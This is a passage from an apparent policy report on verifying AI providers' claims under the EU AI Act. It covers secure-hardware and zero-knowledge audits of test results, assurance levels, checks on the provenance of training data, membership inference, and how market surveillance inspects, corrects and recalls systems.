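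Secure hardware can provide that evidence. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The provider sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test data and test code.
2. The hardware decrypts them inside the protected area, calculates their hashes and runs the test.
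3. It signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When customers use the model later, the same kind of hardware can confirm that they are using the version with that score.

The researchers ran three tests of 500 questions each on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their secure hardware had no graphics processor, so the model ran on ordinary processors, which made it 21.7 times as expensive to run. The secure mode roughly doubled that cost. In total, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, and the model ran about 100 times slower. The researchers expect the cost to fall to about five times the normal level on graphics processors with built-in protection.

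They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions in one test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor. A signed score applies only to the version that ran, so if a provider sells the full model, the proof would be valid but wouldn't cover that product. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware.

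Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and they do not depend on special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed publishing each test result with such a proof and a hash of the model's parameters. Anyone could then check that the hidden model produced the result, and customers could later check that they were using the same model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models, proving that hidden parameters give a stated result on a stated set of texts.

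The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which depends heavily on the model and the method. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports results for a small image model, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports them for a 7-billion-parameter language model. *Maverick* (2026) gives figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a faster system that does not keep the model secret.

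| System | Model | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters | 2.2 seconds per image | Not given |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400.7 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds for one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens | About 21 seconds |

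At zkPyTorch's speed, a provider could prove the results for 200 images in a little over seven minutes, although a larger X-ray model would take longer. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, a CV-screening test with 1,000 applications of that length would cost $64, a small sum compared with an assessor's salary, and take about 26 hours on one graphics processor. FlashProve is still too slow for tests with long answers, because by default each proof covers only one token. By Solberg's figures, the time falls to about nine seconds per prompt when FlashProve handles many prompts together.

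Sable's proofs take so little computation partly because they reveal some information about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's parameters, so Sable is meant for models whose parameters are already public. Sable also has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5 model picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so the proof would cover the provider's product only if the provider sold the converted version.

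*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs less computing and proves only part of the calculation. The provider commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values that the checker requests. The check takes about 12 milliseconds. A single check could miss a false answer, but a provider that cheated often would be increasingly likely to be caught.

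None of these techniques shows that the test was the right one. A perfect proof could confirm that the software detected 95% of 200 unusually easy cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can have a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The paper's remedy is test data independent of the model. Cryptographic proof can replace much of the second and fourth steps, but the assessor still has to define the claim, judge the test design and find new cases.

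For most high-risk systems, an assessor who visits the provider, checks the hash and watches the test run will get evidence similar to that from a proof, with less effort. Proofs are more attractive when the provider won't give anyone access to the model, or when thousands of customers want to know whether they are using the version that passed.

### How much assurance an audit gives

An auditor who reports having "checked the test results" may have read a table or spent months repeating the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear. The levels are for audits of companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and they cover security and management as well as test results.

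| Level | Duration | Access | Typical work | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with some internal information | The auditor's own tests and a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs and training data | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; checking that the tested models are the ones in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
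| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and records | Continuous monitoring of models and computing power | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware and unannounced inspections | Cryptographic and physical checks by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

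Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered the first achievable in January 2026 and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of that year. The third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, and these would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

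These levels cost too much to use directly for most high-risk systems. Even the first costs at least 20 times the $15,000 in salary for a 25-day assessment. But an assessor of X-ray software has a much narrower question to answer, and can repeat a sample of tests and confirm the model version, the two main methods of the second level, in a few days. An assessor who only reads the file does not meet even the first level, which includes the auditor's own tests.

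Certificates under the AI Act could also state the level of assurance. A hospital that buys certified X-ray software currently has no simple way to find out whether the notified body only reviewed the test design or also tested the software on new cases. The notified body could state how many cases it tested itself, where they came from and the interval it calculated from them. A provider whose software had passed a demanding test would have good reason to want those figures on the certificate.

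## Checking claims about where training data came from

An assessor can check a test score by running the test again. Claims about training data are harder to check, because they concern something the provider did months or years earlier, and a finished model contains no list of the data it was trained on.

The company behind the CV-screening tool might state that it trained its model on 200,000 CVs from a staffing agency, with the applicants' consent. An assessor has to check four claims in that statement separately, because each needs different evidence.

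| Claim | For the CV-screening tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The company trained the model on the listed CVs | Training logs, hashes of the files, a partial re-run of the training, statistical tests on the model |
| Completeness | It used nothing else | A record of everything that went into the training, including the training of any model it started from |
| Lawfulness | It had the right to use the CVs | Licences, contracts and consent forms, and a legal judgement on whether they cover training |
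| Representativeness | The CVs resemble those of the people the tool will rank | Statistics on the data, compared with statistics on those people |

The hardest of these claims to verify is that a company has disclosed all of its training data. An assessor needs only one known dataset to confirm that a model was trained on it, but to confirm that the disclosure is complete, the assessor has to rule out all other data. An assessor can test whether a model has seen a particular CV only if it has that CV, and a company that secretly copied CVs from a website will not hand them over.

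Testing a model cannot show whether its training data was obtained lawfully, because a model trained on licensed CVs is identical to one trained on stolen copies of the same CVs. Representativeness is easier to check, since the assessor can study the data without the model. If women make up 48% of applicants but wrote only 22% of the CVs, they are underrepresented. But this comparison is unreliable if the company discloses only part of the data, for example by showing the assessor 200,000 well-balanced CVs and leaving out a million others.

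### What providers must record

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow set practices for managing their data. These practices cover how the provider collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They also cover labelling, cleaning, possible biases and gaps. Buscemi and colleagues summarise the article as requiring data sets to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. "Complete" here means that the data cover what the system needs for its purpose, not that the provider has declared all the data it used.

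Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must, where relevant, describe the training data sets, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must also explain how the provider used any pre-trained system from another company. Neither provision expressly requires hashes of the training files or a log of the training run, although these would be the best evidence that the provider used the data it describes and described all the data it used.

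The European Union's July 2026 amendment lets small and mid-sized companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. How much an assessor learns about these companies' data will depend on how the Commission designs the form.

Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. Developers must name large public data sets and the most heavily scraped websites, and describe in general terms other sources, such as licensed material, users' data and text generated by AI. The requirement also covers free and open-source models. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

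A newspaper can use such a summary to find out whether a developer scraped its website heavily. The summary is much less useful for finding out whether one article or one CV was used, because developers do not have to list individual works. The summary is also the developer's own account, and readers cannot check it against the model.

### When another company trained the model

The CV company may have fine-tuned a large developer's language model, meaning that it trained the model further on its own CVs. The company can document those CVs, but only the developer knows what data the original model was trained on. The assessor's right to see the provider's data sets does not help here, because the CV company, as the provider, never had the developer's data.

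It is also unclear whether Article 10's quality criteria apply to the original model's training data in this case. On a strict reading they do, and the CV company could not confirm that the data meet them. On a looser reading they apply only to the CVs, so most of the data that shaped the tool would go unchecked.

The EU AI Act gives the company three ways to get information from its supplier. One is Article 53, which requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on the model what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how it was selected. Most free and open-source models are exempt from this duty.

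Another way is the written agreement with suppliers that the amended Article 25(4) requires. The article exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, which closes part of the gap in Article 53. An agreement may still be difficult to get, because a company can download a free model without the developer knowing, and the developer may not want to sign one.

The article does not mention training data, so the two sides have to agree on what information is "necessary" for the provider to comply. A start-up has little power to make one of the largest AI companies hand over a list of data sources. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, and a standard clause on data provenance would help small providers most.

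The third way, Article 25(2), applies when a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must supply documentation and access for testing and, where relevant, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. But the provider can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out such a change, so a sentence in the terms of sale could be enough to keep the assessor from finding out where the data came from. This exception applies only to Article 25(2), so on a literal reading, a company that knowingly supplies its system for a high-risk product still needs a written agreement under Article 25(4).

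The amendment also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching either duty. A supplier that refuses to discuss its data will risk a fine only once Article 25 applies, which for Annex III systems is in December 2027.

### Checking the documents

For the data the provider does hold, the assessor can start by matching each data set on the provider's list to a licence or contract. It then checks who granted the rights, whether that party owned them, and whether they cover training an AI model. An agency that collected CVs to fill vacancies, for example, may have had no right to pass them on for another purpose.

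Download records can show when the training files arrived and where they came from, and logs from the training computers can show which folders the training program opened. A folder that appears in the logs but not on the provider's list is one of the few signs of undeclared data that an assessor can find without re-running anything. A dishonest provider can edit its logs, so copies held by an outside cloud company are more convincing.

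The assessor can then compare the hashes the agency calculates from its own files with those in the provider's training records. If they match, the provider has not altered the files since delivery. This works only if the provider recorded the hashes at the time of training.

Finally, the assessor traces a random sample of records back to their sources. If it traces 300 CVs and finds valid consent for all of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the listed CVs lack valid consent. This check can't detect CVs missing from the list, because the assessor samples only listed ones.

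Tracing matters because licence labels are often wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 public text data sets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information in more than 70% of cases and had an error rate above 50%. Many data sets combine older ones, and the original licence conditions get lost in the process. A provider can therefore copy a licence from a hosting site in good faith and still have no right to use the data.

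Permissions also change. In 2024 the same group examined about 14,000 websites used in several large data sets and found that, within the previous year, many owners had begun to forbid AI companies from collecting their content. An assessor therefore needs the date of collection as well as the name of the website.

### Testing whether a model has seen a document

If the documents are missing or suspicious, the assessor can test the model itself. Membership inference is a way of judging from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data. Training makes a language model better at predicting the text it trains on, so the assessor runs the document through the model and scores it by how well the model predicts each word. If the score is high enough, the assessor flags the document as training data.

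Researchers usually measure the quality of such a test by its AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen training document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests for whether a text was in the training data, using public research models with up to 12 billion parameters. No test scored above 0.6 on any material except computer code. The scores were low partly because the models had gone through a huge collection of text only about once, so a single document left little trace, and partly because documents overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles from outside the training data also appeared in it.

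Earlier studies had reported better results, often because they compared old documents with new ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed the problem with two sets of Wikipedia articles, one several years older than the other. The model had trained on neither set, but a well-known test still identified the older articles as training data, with an AUC of 0.7, because it was detecting the age of the text.

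A stronger kind of test uses reference models. The assessor trains many models similar to the suspect one, some with the disputed document and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models to test this method for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model they trained in the usual way, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the largest, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. No assessor could afford to train 128 models similar to a commercial one for such a weak result.

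Membership inference works better when a model is trained on the same data repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full data set and another of the same design twice on half of it. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Companies often train on a small, specialised data set many times, so membership inference may work better on the CVs used for fine-tuning than on the data used to train the original model.

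A company can dispute even a successful test. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests that correctly flag a training record often flag similar records too. Two nurses who studied at the same college and used the same template may have very similar CVs. If the test flags one CV, the company can reply that it trained its model on the other.

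### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show what a weak test can and cannot do. Suppose a test flags 10% of the documents a company used in training and 1% of those it did not use. A job website suspects the CV company of copying 1,000 CVs from its pages.

| | The company used none | The company used 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Used CVs that the test flags | 0 | 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 8 |
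| Total flagged | 10 | 28 |

If the company had used none of the CVs, the chance of 28 or more flags would be less than one in 100,000, so the result is strong evidence that it used some of them. The expected number of flags is 10 plus 0.09 for each CV used, so a rough estimate from 28 flags is (28 − 10) ÷ 0.09 = 200 CVs used. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between about 90 and 310.

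The test still cannot prove that the company used any particular CV, since eight of the 28 it flags are false alarms. It also misses 180 of the 200 CVs the company used, so an applicant whose CV it does not flag learns almost nothing.

The strength of this evidence depends on the false-alarm rate being 1%. If the true rate for CVs like these were 2.8%, the test would flag about 28 of them even if the company had used none. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. The website would need to know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed CVs, and it cannot retrain the model to find out.

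Measuring the rate on other documents does not solve the problem, because they may differ from the disputed article in age or style. Zhang and colleagues reject even unpublished drafts of the article as a comparison. Once the article is public, other people quote it, and a model can learn its wording from those quotes without training on the original.

Their argument is convincing for an outsider who wants to prove a case in court. An assessor inside the company can also examine the logs and files. It would have good reason to search the company's storage for the website's CVs after seeing 28 flags, and it would not need to prove anything from the flags alone.

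### Testing whole data sets

The calculation works because it adds up many weak signals. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise concluded that membership inference works on language models only when the tester presents many documents together. Dataset inference builds this idea into a formal test. In the version by Maini and colleagues, it has four steps:

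1. The owner of the data supplies the disputed documents and a set of similar ones that it never published.
2. The assessor runs half of each set through the model and calculates many different membership scores.
3. It works out which combination of scores best separates the two sets.
4. It applies that combination to the other halves and tests statistically whether the disputed documents still stand out.

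With 1,000 passages, the method detected the training data in every part of a large public collection and raised no false alarms. However, it needs unpublished documents of the same kind, which a novelist may have but the owner of a scraped website usually does not.

In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried the method on five small data sets that they had added to the training data of a model with 410 million parameters. The method detected only two. Their result differs from that of Maini and colleagues partly because they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm rather than 10%. At 10%, the method would have detected four.

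A company may have trained on disputed data even if a test fails to detect it. Shetty and colleagues, who work for the bank JPMorgan Chase, developed a test to show that data was not used. It starts from a reference model that cannot have been trained on the disputed data, for example because its training ended before the data existed. The assessor trains a copy of this model on the disputed data while also training it to imitate the suspect model. For each of the three models, the assessor then ranks the documents from easiest to hardest to predict. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the reference model's than to the copy's, the suspect model was probably not trained on the data.

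The test correctly cleared models with up to 6.9 billion parameters of using eight data sets, and it needed only about 150 documents. In the main experiment, it never cleared a model that had used the data. But when the researchers used either of two smaller reference models, it wrongly cleared the model being tested of using three of four data sets. They checked for wrong clearances only on the 410-million-parameter model. For a leading commercial model, an assessor may not find a reference model that is capable enough and has a known training history. The test also assumes that the company used all of a data set or none of it.

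*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the share of a data set that a developer used, as the calculation above did. The method compares the disputed images with altered versions of them, which cannot have been in the training data. On an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, it took 42.5 minutes on one graphics processor for 1,000 images, while an earlier method would have needed over 1,500 hours. Its estimates were off by about six percentage points on average.

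The tests covered only image generators and left out the case in which the developer used none of the images. An estimate of 5% could therefore mean a little use or none. The method is promising for a hospital that already knows a company trained on some of its X-rays and wants to know how many, although X-ray classifiers work differently from image generators.

### Marking data in advance

Data owners who plan ahead can get much firmer evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later assigns that number a higher probability than nearly all other nine-digit numbers, it almost certainly trained on the article. The false-alarm rate is known exactly because the publisher chose the number at random. If the number ranks among the top 1,000 of a billion possibilities, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a million.

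*STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes a less conspicuous mark. The owner creates several rewordings of each document, publishes one and keeps the others secret. If a model consistently predicts the published wording better than the secret ones, it has probably been trained on it. The method raised no false alarms when tested on five models, with one to nine billion parameters, that had not been trained on the data.

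A third kind of evidence, which needs no preparation, is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Coincidence is not a credible explanation for such a match. But most training documents cannot be extracted this way, so failing to extract a document does not show that the model wasn't trained on it. None of the three kinds of evidence helps auditors check claims about CVs or X-rays that a company collected years ago and the model does not repeat.

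### Auditing the training run

Instead of looking for traces in the finished model, an assessor can check the history of its training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this approach proof-of-training-data. The provider hands over its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The check then works as follows:

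1. The provider calculates a number from the hashes of all its training data. This number fixes both the model's random starting values and the order of the data, so the provider cannot choose either to fit a false story.
2. The assessor takes about 1% of the data and checks whether the model's predictions for each item improved at the checkpoint right after it supposedly trained on that item.
3. It measures how much the model changed between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
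4. It re-runs suspicious stretches of the training and compares the results with the provider's checkpoints.

The first three steps take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting the re-runs. The researchers simulated several kinds of cheating on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and confirmed the memory effect behind the second step on models with up to a billion parameters. They could detect when a provider had joined two training runs together or skipped even a small part of the data it claimed to have used.

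Undeclared extra data are the hardest to catch. The second step cannot find them, because the assessor has no copy to test. Re-running a stretch of training can, because the result will differ from the provider's checkpoint. The researchers detected an addition of only 5% this way, but the assessor must re-run a stretch where data were added. Suppose a training run has 18 stretches and the assessor re-runs three at random. The assessor will miss the undeclared data about 10% of the time if the provider added them to half the stretches, and about 69% of the time if it added them to only two.

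A large addition to a few stretches would show up as a jump in the third step, but a modest one would not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It gives good evidence that a provider did not train on a large hidden collection, but hardly any evidence about whether the provider trained on 5,000 stolen CVs.

An assessor must also check that the training history goes back far enough. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, points out that a developer could train a model on privately scraped data first and then on the declared data. If the CV company's records begin with another developer's finished model, they cannot show that the declared data includes everything used before that point.

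To check a claim by re-running the training, the assessor needs computers similar to the provider's and access to its most valuable secrets. Results vary slightly between processors, so even a correct re-run on a different processor won't match the original exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control this variation. In one example, training and auditing a single update of an image model took six seconds.

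### Signed records and mathematical proofs

Secure hardware, which Schnabl and colleagues used to sign test results, could also sign a record of training. It would hash every file that enters, run the training program and sign a statement linking these hashes to the finished model. If the model's weights started at random values, the record would show that the model was trained on the listed files and no others, because no data could reach it without being hashed.

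Providers would have to train inside the protected hardware from the beginning, because it cannot sign a record of training that has already happened. Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of running a finished model on one machine. But training a large model involves thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, and every processor and connection would need protection.

Zero-knowledge proofs could cover the training history as well as test results. The provider publishes a hash of its data and proves, for each update, that the new parameters follow from the old ones and the data. In Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, each proof also confirms the one before it. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), this keeps the final proof the same size however long the training lasts.

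Proving how a small model was trained takes a manageable amount of time. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites a system for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that many lenders use for credit scoring. The system took 72 seconds to make one training pass over about 262,000 records and prove the result. *zkDL* (2023) needed less than a second per update for a neural network with 10 million parameters, so 100,000 updates would take up to 28 hours. Proofs of training are still far behind proofs of test results, since FlashProve can already prove single answers from a model about 40,000 times as large as that network.

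Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove than full training, because the provider can leave most of the model unchanged and train a small number of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving takes about 17 seconds per step, or nearly two days for 10,000 steps, and that checking the final proof takes a fifth of a second on a laptop. The CV company could prove its own fine-tuning with that amount of computation, but not the training of the model it started from.

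The label "proof of training" can also be too strong. Besides proving test results, *zkLLMPoT* can compare two versions of a model. This comparison can show that training had an effect, but not which data the developer used.

| Method | Largest model shown | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple membership inference (Duan and colleagues) | 12 billion parameters | AUC of 0.6 or less, except on code | A few runs of the model per document |
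| Membership inference with reference models (Hayes and colleagues) | 1 billion | AUC below 0.7 after normal training | Training 128 extra models |
| Test for non-use (Shetty and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Cleared all eight unused data sets, but unreliable with a small reference model | Further training of one reference model |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | Catches false histories, misses small additions | 1.3% of the training cost, plus re-runs |
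| Zero-knowledge proof of training (*zkDL*) | 10 million | A false proof is practically impossible | Up to a second per update |

Even a complete and accurate record of a model's training data may not reveal the original sources. A developer can use one model to generate text and then train a second model on it. The second model's record would truthfully list only generated text, even if the first model learned from stolen books. An assessor who finds generated data in the record should therefore ask which model produced it and what that model's developer discloses about its training.

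If a provider has already trained its system, an assessor will mostly have to rely on contracts, logs and a traced sample. Providers that haven't started training can provide better evidence at little expense. They can hash every file and deposit the list of hashes with an outsider before training, then save checkpoints during training. A notified body or a large customer could start asking for these records now, before many of the models it will have to assess are trained.

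## Inspecting systems after they are on the market

The hashes, logs and checkpoints that a provider saves during training also help whoever inspects the system after it is sold. For most Annex III systems, such as CV-screening tools, the market surveillance authority will be the first outsider to see these records.

### Choosing what to inspect

An authority responsible for hiring tools may know of hundreds but have enough staff to examine only a few dozen a year. It will choose some of these in response to complaints, which anyone who suspects a violation can file under the AI Act. However, few rejected applicants can tell when a tool has treated them unfairly.

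Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls the reports an "early warning system" that helps authorities find harmful patterns. Reporting works best for harm that someone notices at once. A provider whose hiring tool ranks women too low has nothing to report until somebody compares the results for many applicants, and the employers may hold those data.

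Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. If chest X-ray software misses a tumour, any report goes through the medical-device system instead. Incident reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office. The July 2026 amendment requires the Office to inform the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened.

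Inspectors can also use the provider's own monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to track how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a plan in the technical documentation. The Commission was going to adopt a binding template for this plan, but the European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their own organisation, but an inspector will find it harder to compare 20 hiring tools if each provider measures something different.

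Some deployers will send in useful information too. Public bodies and certain private ones, such as banks that use credit scoring, must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and notify the authority of the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. An ordinary private employer with a CV-screening tool does not have this duty.

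All these sources depend on someone noticing or disclosing a problem. To find other problems, an authority can draw a random sample of systems from the EU database, where providers must register most Annex III systems. The database does not cover AI in products such as lifts and toys, so inspectors of those products need another list.

### How many systems to sample

Suppose a database lists 1,000 systems, 50 of them break the rules, and an authority inspects 50 at random. The chance that the first system it picks is sound is 950 in 1,000. If so, 949 sound systems remain among the other 999, and so on. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives the chance of finding no violation:

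(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × (901 ÷ 951) ≈ 0.07

The authority therefore has a 7% chance of finding nothing, even if its inspectors recognise every violation they come across. On average it would find two or three of the 50 offenders.

| Systems that break the rules | Systems inspected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 50 | 7% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 57 | 5% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 50 | 60% |
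| 10 of 1,000 | 258 | 5% |

Finding rare violations this way takes many inspectors. At 25 person-days per inspection and 200 working days a year, 50 inspections need about six full-time inspectors, and 258 need 32. If an authority inspects 50 systems and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 57 of the 1,000 break the rules. That result is useful, but it would not justify announcing that the market complies.

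The authority will find more offenders if it targets its inspections. Suppose 250 of the systems have attracted complaints or incident reports, and 30 of the 50 offenders are among them. If the authority picks its 50 systems from this group, it will find six offenders on average, and the chance of finding none drops below one in 1,000.

The authority would also get a distorted picture, because it would find violations in about 12% of the systems it inspected, although only 5% of all systems break the rules. It would never look at the other 750 systems, including 20 that break the rules but whose victims have not complained. If it found fewer violations the following year, it could not tell whether companies had improved or complaints had led it to different systems.

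Combining targeted and random inspections would let the authority catch offenders while also gathering evidence about the whole market. With 35 targeted and 15 random inspections a year, it would still find about four offenders a year in the targeted group. After four years it would have 60 random results, enough for a reasonable estimate of the whole market if the market had not changed much in the meantime.

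### From the first request to a recall

If the authority chooses the CV-screening tool, it examines the documentation and data sets, and repeats the provider's tests or runs its own. It can examine the source code only as a last resort.

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a formal evaluation when the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, including those unrelated to the original suspicion. The authority must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, and if fundamental rights are at risk, it must work with bodies such as the equality body. Authorities can carry out random checks without such a reason, because general EU market surveillance law already requires them to check products on an adequate scale.

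If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order, and then at most 15 working days to comply. Three weeks is enough to switch off a faulty feature, but often too little to collect new CVs, retrain the model and test it properly, so many providers will probably withdraw the tool for a while or restrict what it does. The correction must cover every affected system the provider has sold in the EU, including those outside the country that inspected it.

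If a provider does not comply in time, its system faces a provisional ban, restriction or recall in that country. The authority must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states what is wrong with the system, where it came from and how the provider defends it.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider reports a serious incident | 15 days after it or the deployer learns of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
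| Authority responds to the report | 7 days |
| Authority evaluates the system | None |
| Provider corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days |
| Other countries or the Commission object to a national ban | 3 months; 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits |
| Commission decides a disputed case | 6 months after the country announced its ban; 60 days for a prohibited practice |

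If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and authorities in the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, every member state must act against the system if the Commission upholds the ban, and the country that imposed the ban must lift it if the Commission does not. If the fault lies in a harmonised standard that the provider followed, the Commission must also start a procedure to deal with the standard.

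If Spain bans the CV-screening tool on 1 March 2028 and no one objects, the other countries have to follow from about 1 June. An objection may delay this until September, and employers in those countries can go on using the tool in the meantime unless their own authority steps in. The longest delay may come before the ban, because the authority can take as long as it likes to evaluate the tool.

The AI Office has its own procedure for the systems it supervises. It can ask a company for information through a simple request or through a formal decision backed by fines. The company may ignore a simple request, but it may not give a misleading answer. The AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the law. It can also order the company to keep data and documents, which is particularly useful for software that changes every week.

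### Providers who declare a listed system not high-risk

Some providers will argue that their system, though its use is listed in Annex III, is not high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority that has sufficient reason to doubt this claim evaluates the classification. If the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into line with all the requirements by a date the authority sets. The 15-day limit does not apply to this work, but a provider that misses the date can face a fine and then the same bans and recalls as any other provider.

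A provider that misclassifies its system by mistake avoids a fine if it corrects the error in time, but one that did so to avoid the requirements faces a fine even if it then complies. This is fair to a small company that misread a difficult rule. However, an authority will rarely be able to prove what a company intended, so this approach also rewards a company that claims a doubtful exception and waits to see whether anyone checks.

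Authorities may use the EU database to look for doubtful claims. The July amendment made that harder because providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. They still register its purpose and the exception they rely on, but an inspector now has to request each provider's reasoning to find weak arguments. The database also leaves out systems whose providers think that Annex III does not cover them at all.

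### When an update creates a new system

These procedures come from the inspection of physical products, which mostly stay the same after they leave the factory. AI providers often update their software, so the system an inspector examines in June may differ from the one the provider assessed in January and the one that rejected an applicant in April. The inspector needs a record of which version ran when. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

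An update requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". A change after sale is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A new assessment is required even if the provider sells no more copies and one existing customer keeps using the modified system. If that customer made the change, it becomes the provider and has to do the assessment itself.

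*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to the case of a retailer that has bought a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. How the definition applies is fairly clear for only one of the changes considered.

| Change | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis | Probably substantial, unless the original assessment covered it |
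| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | How far a purpose can widen within one listed use |
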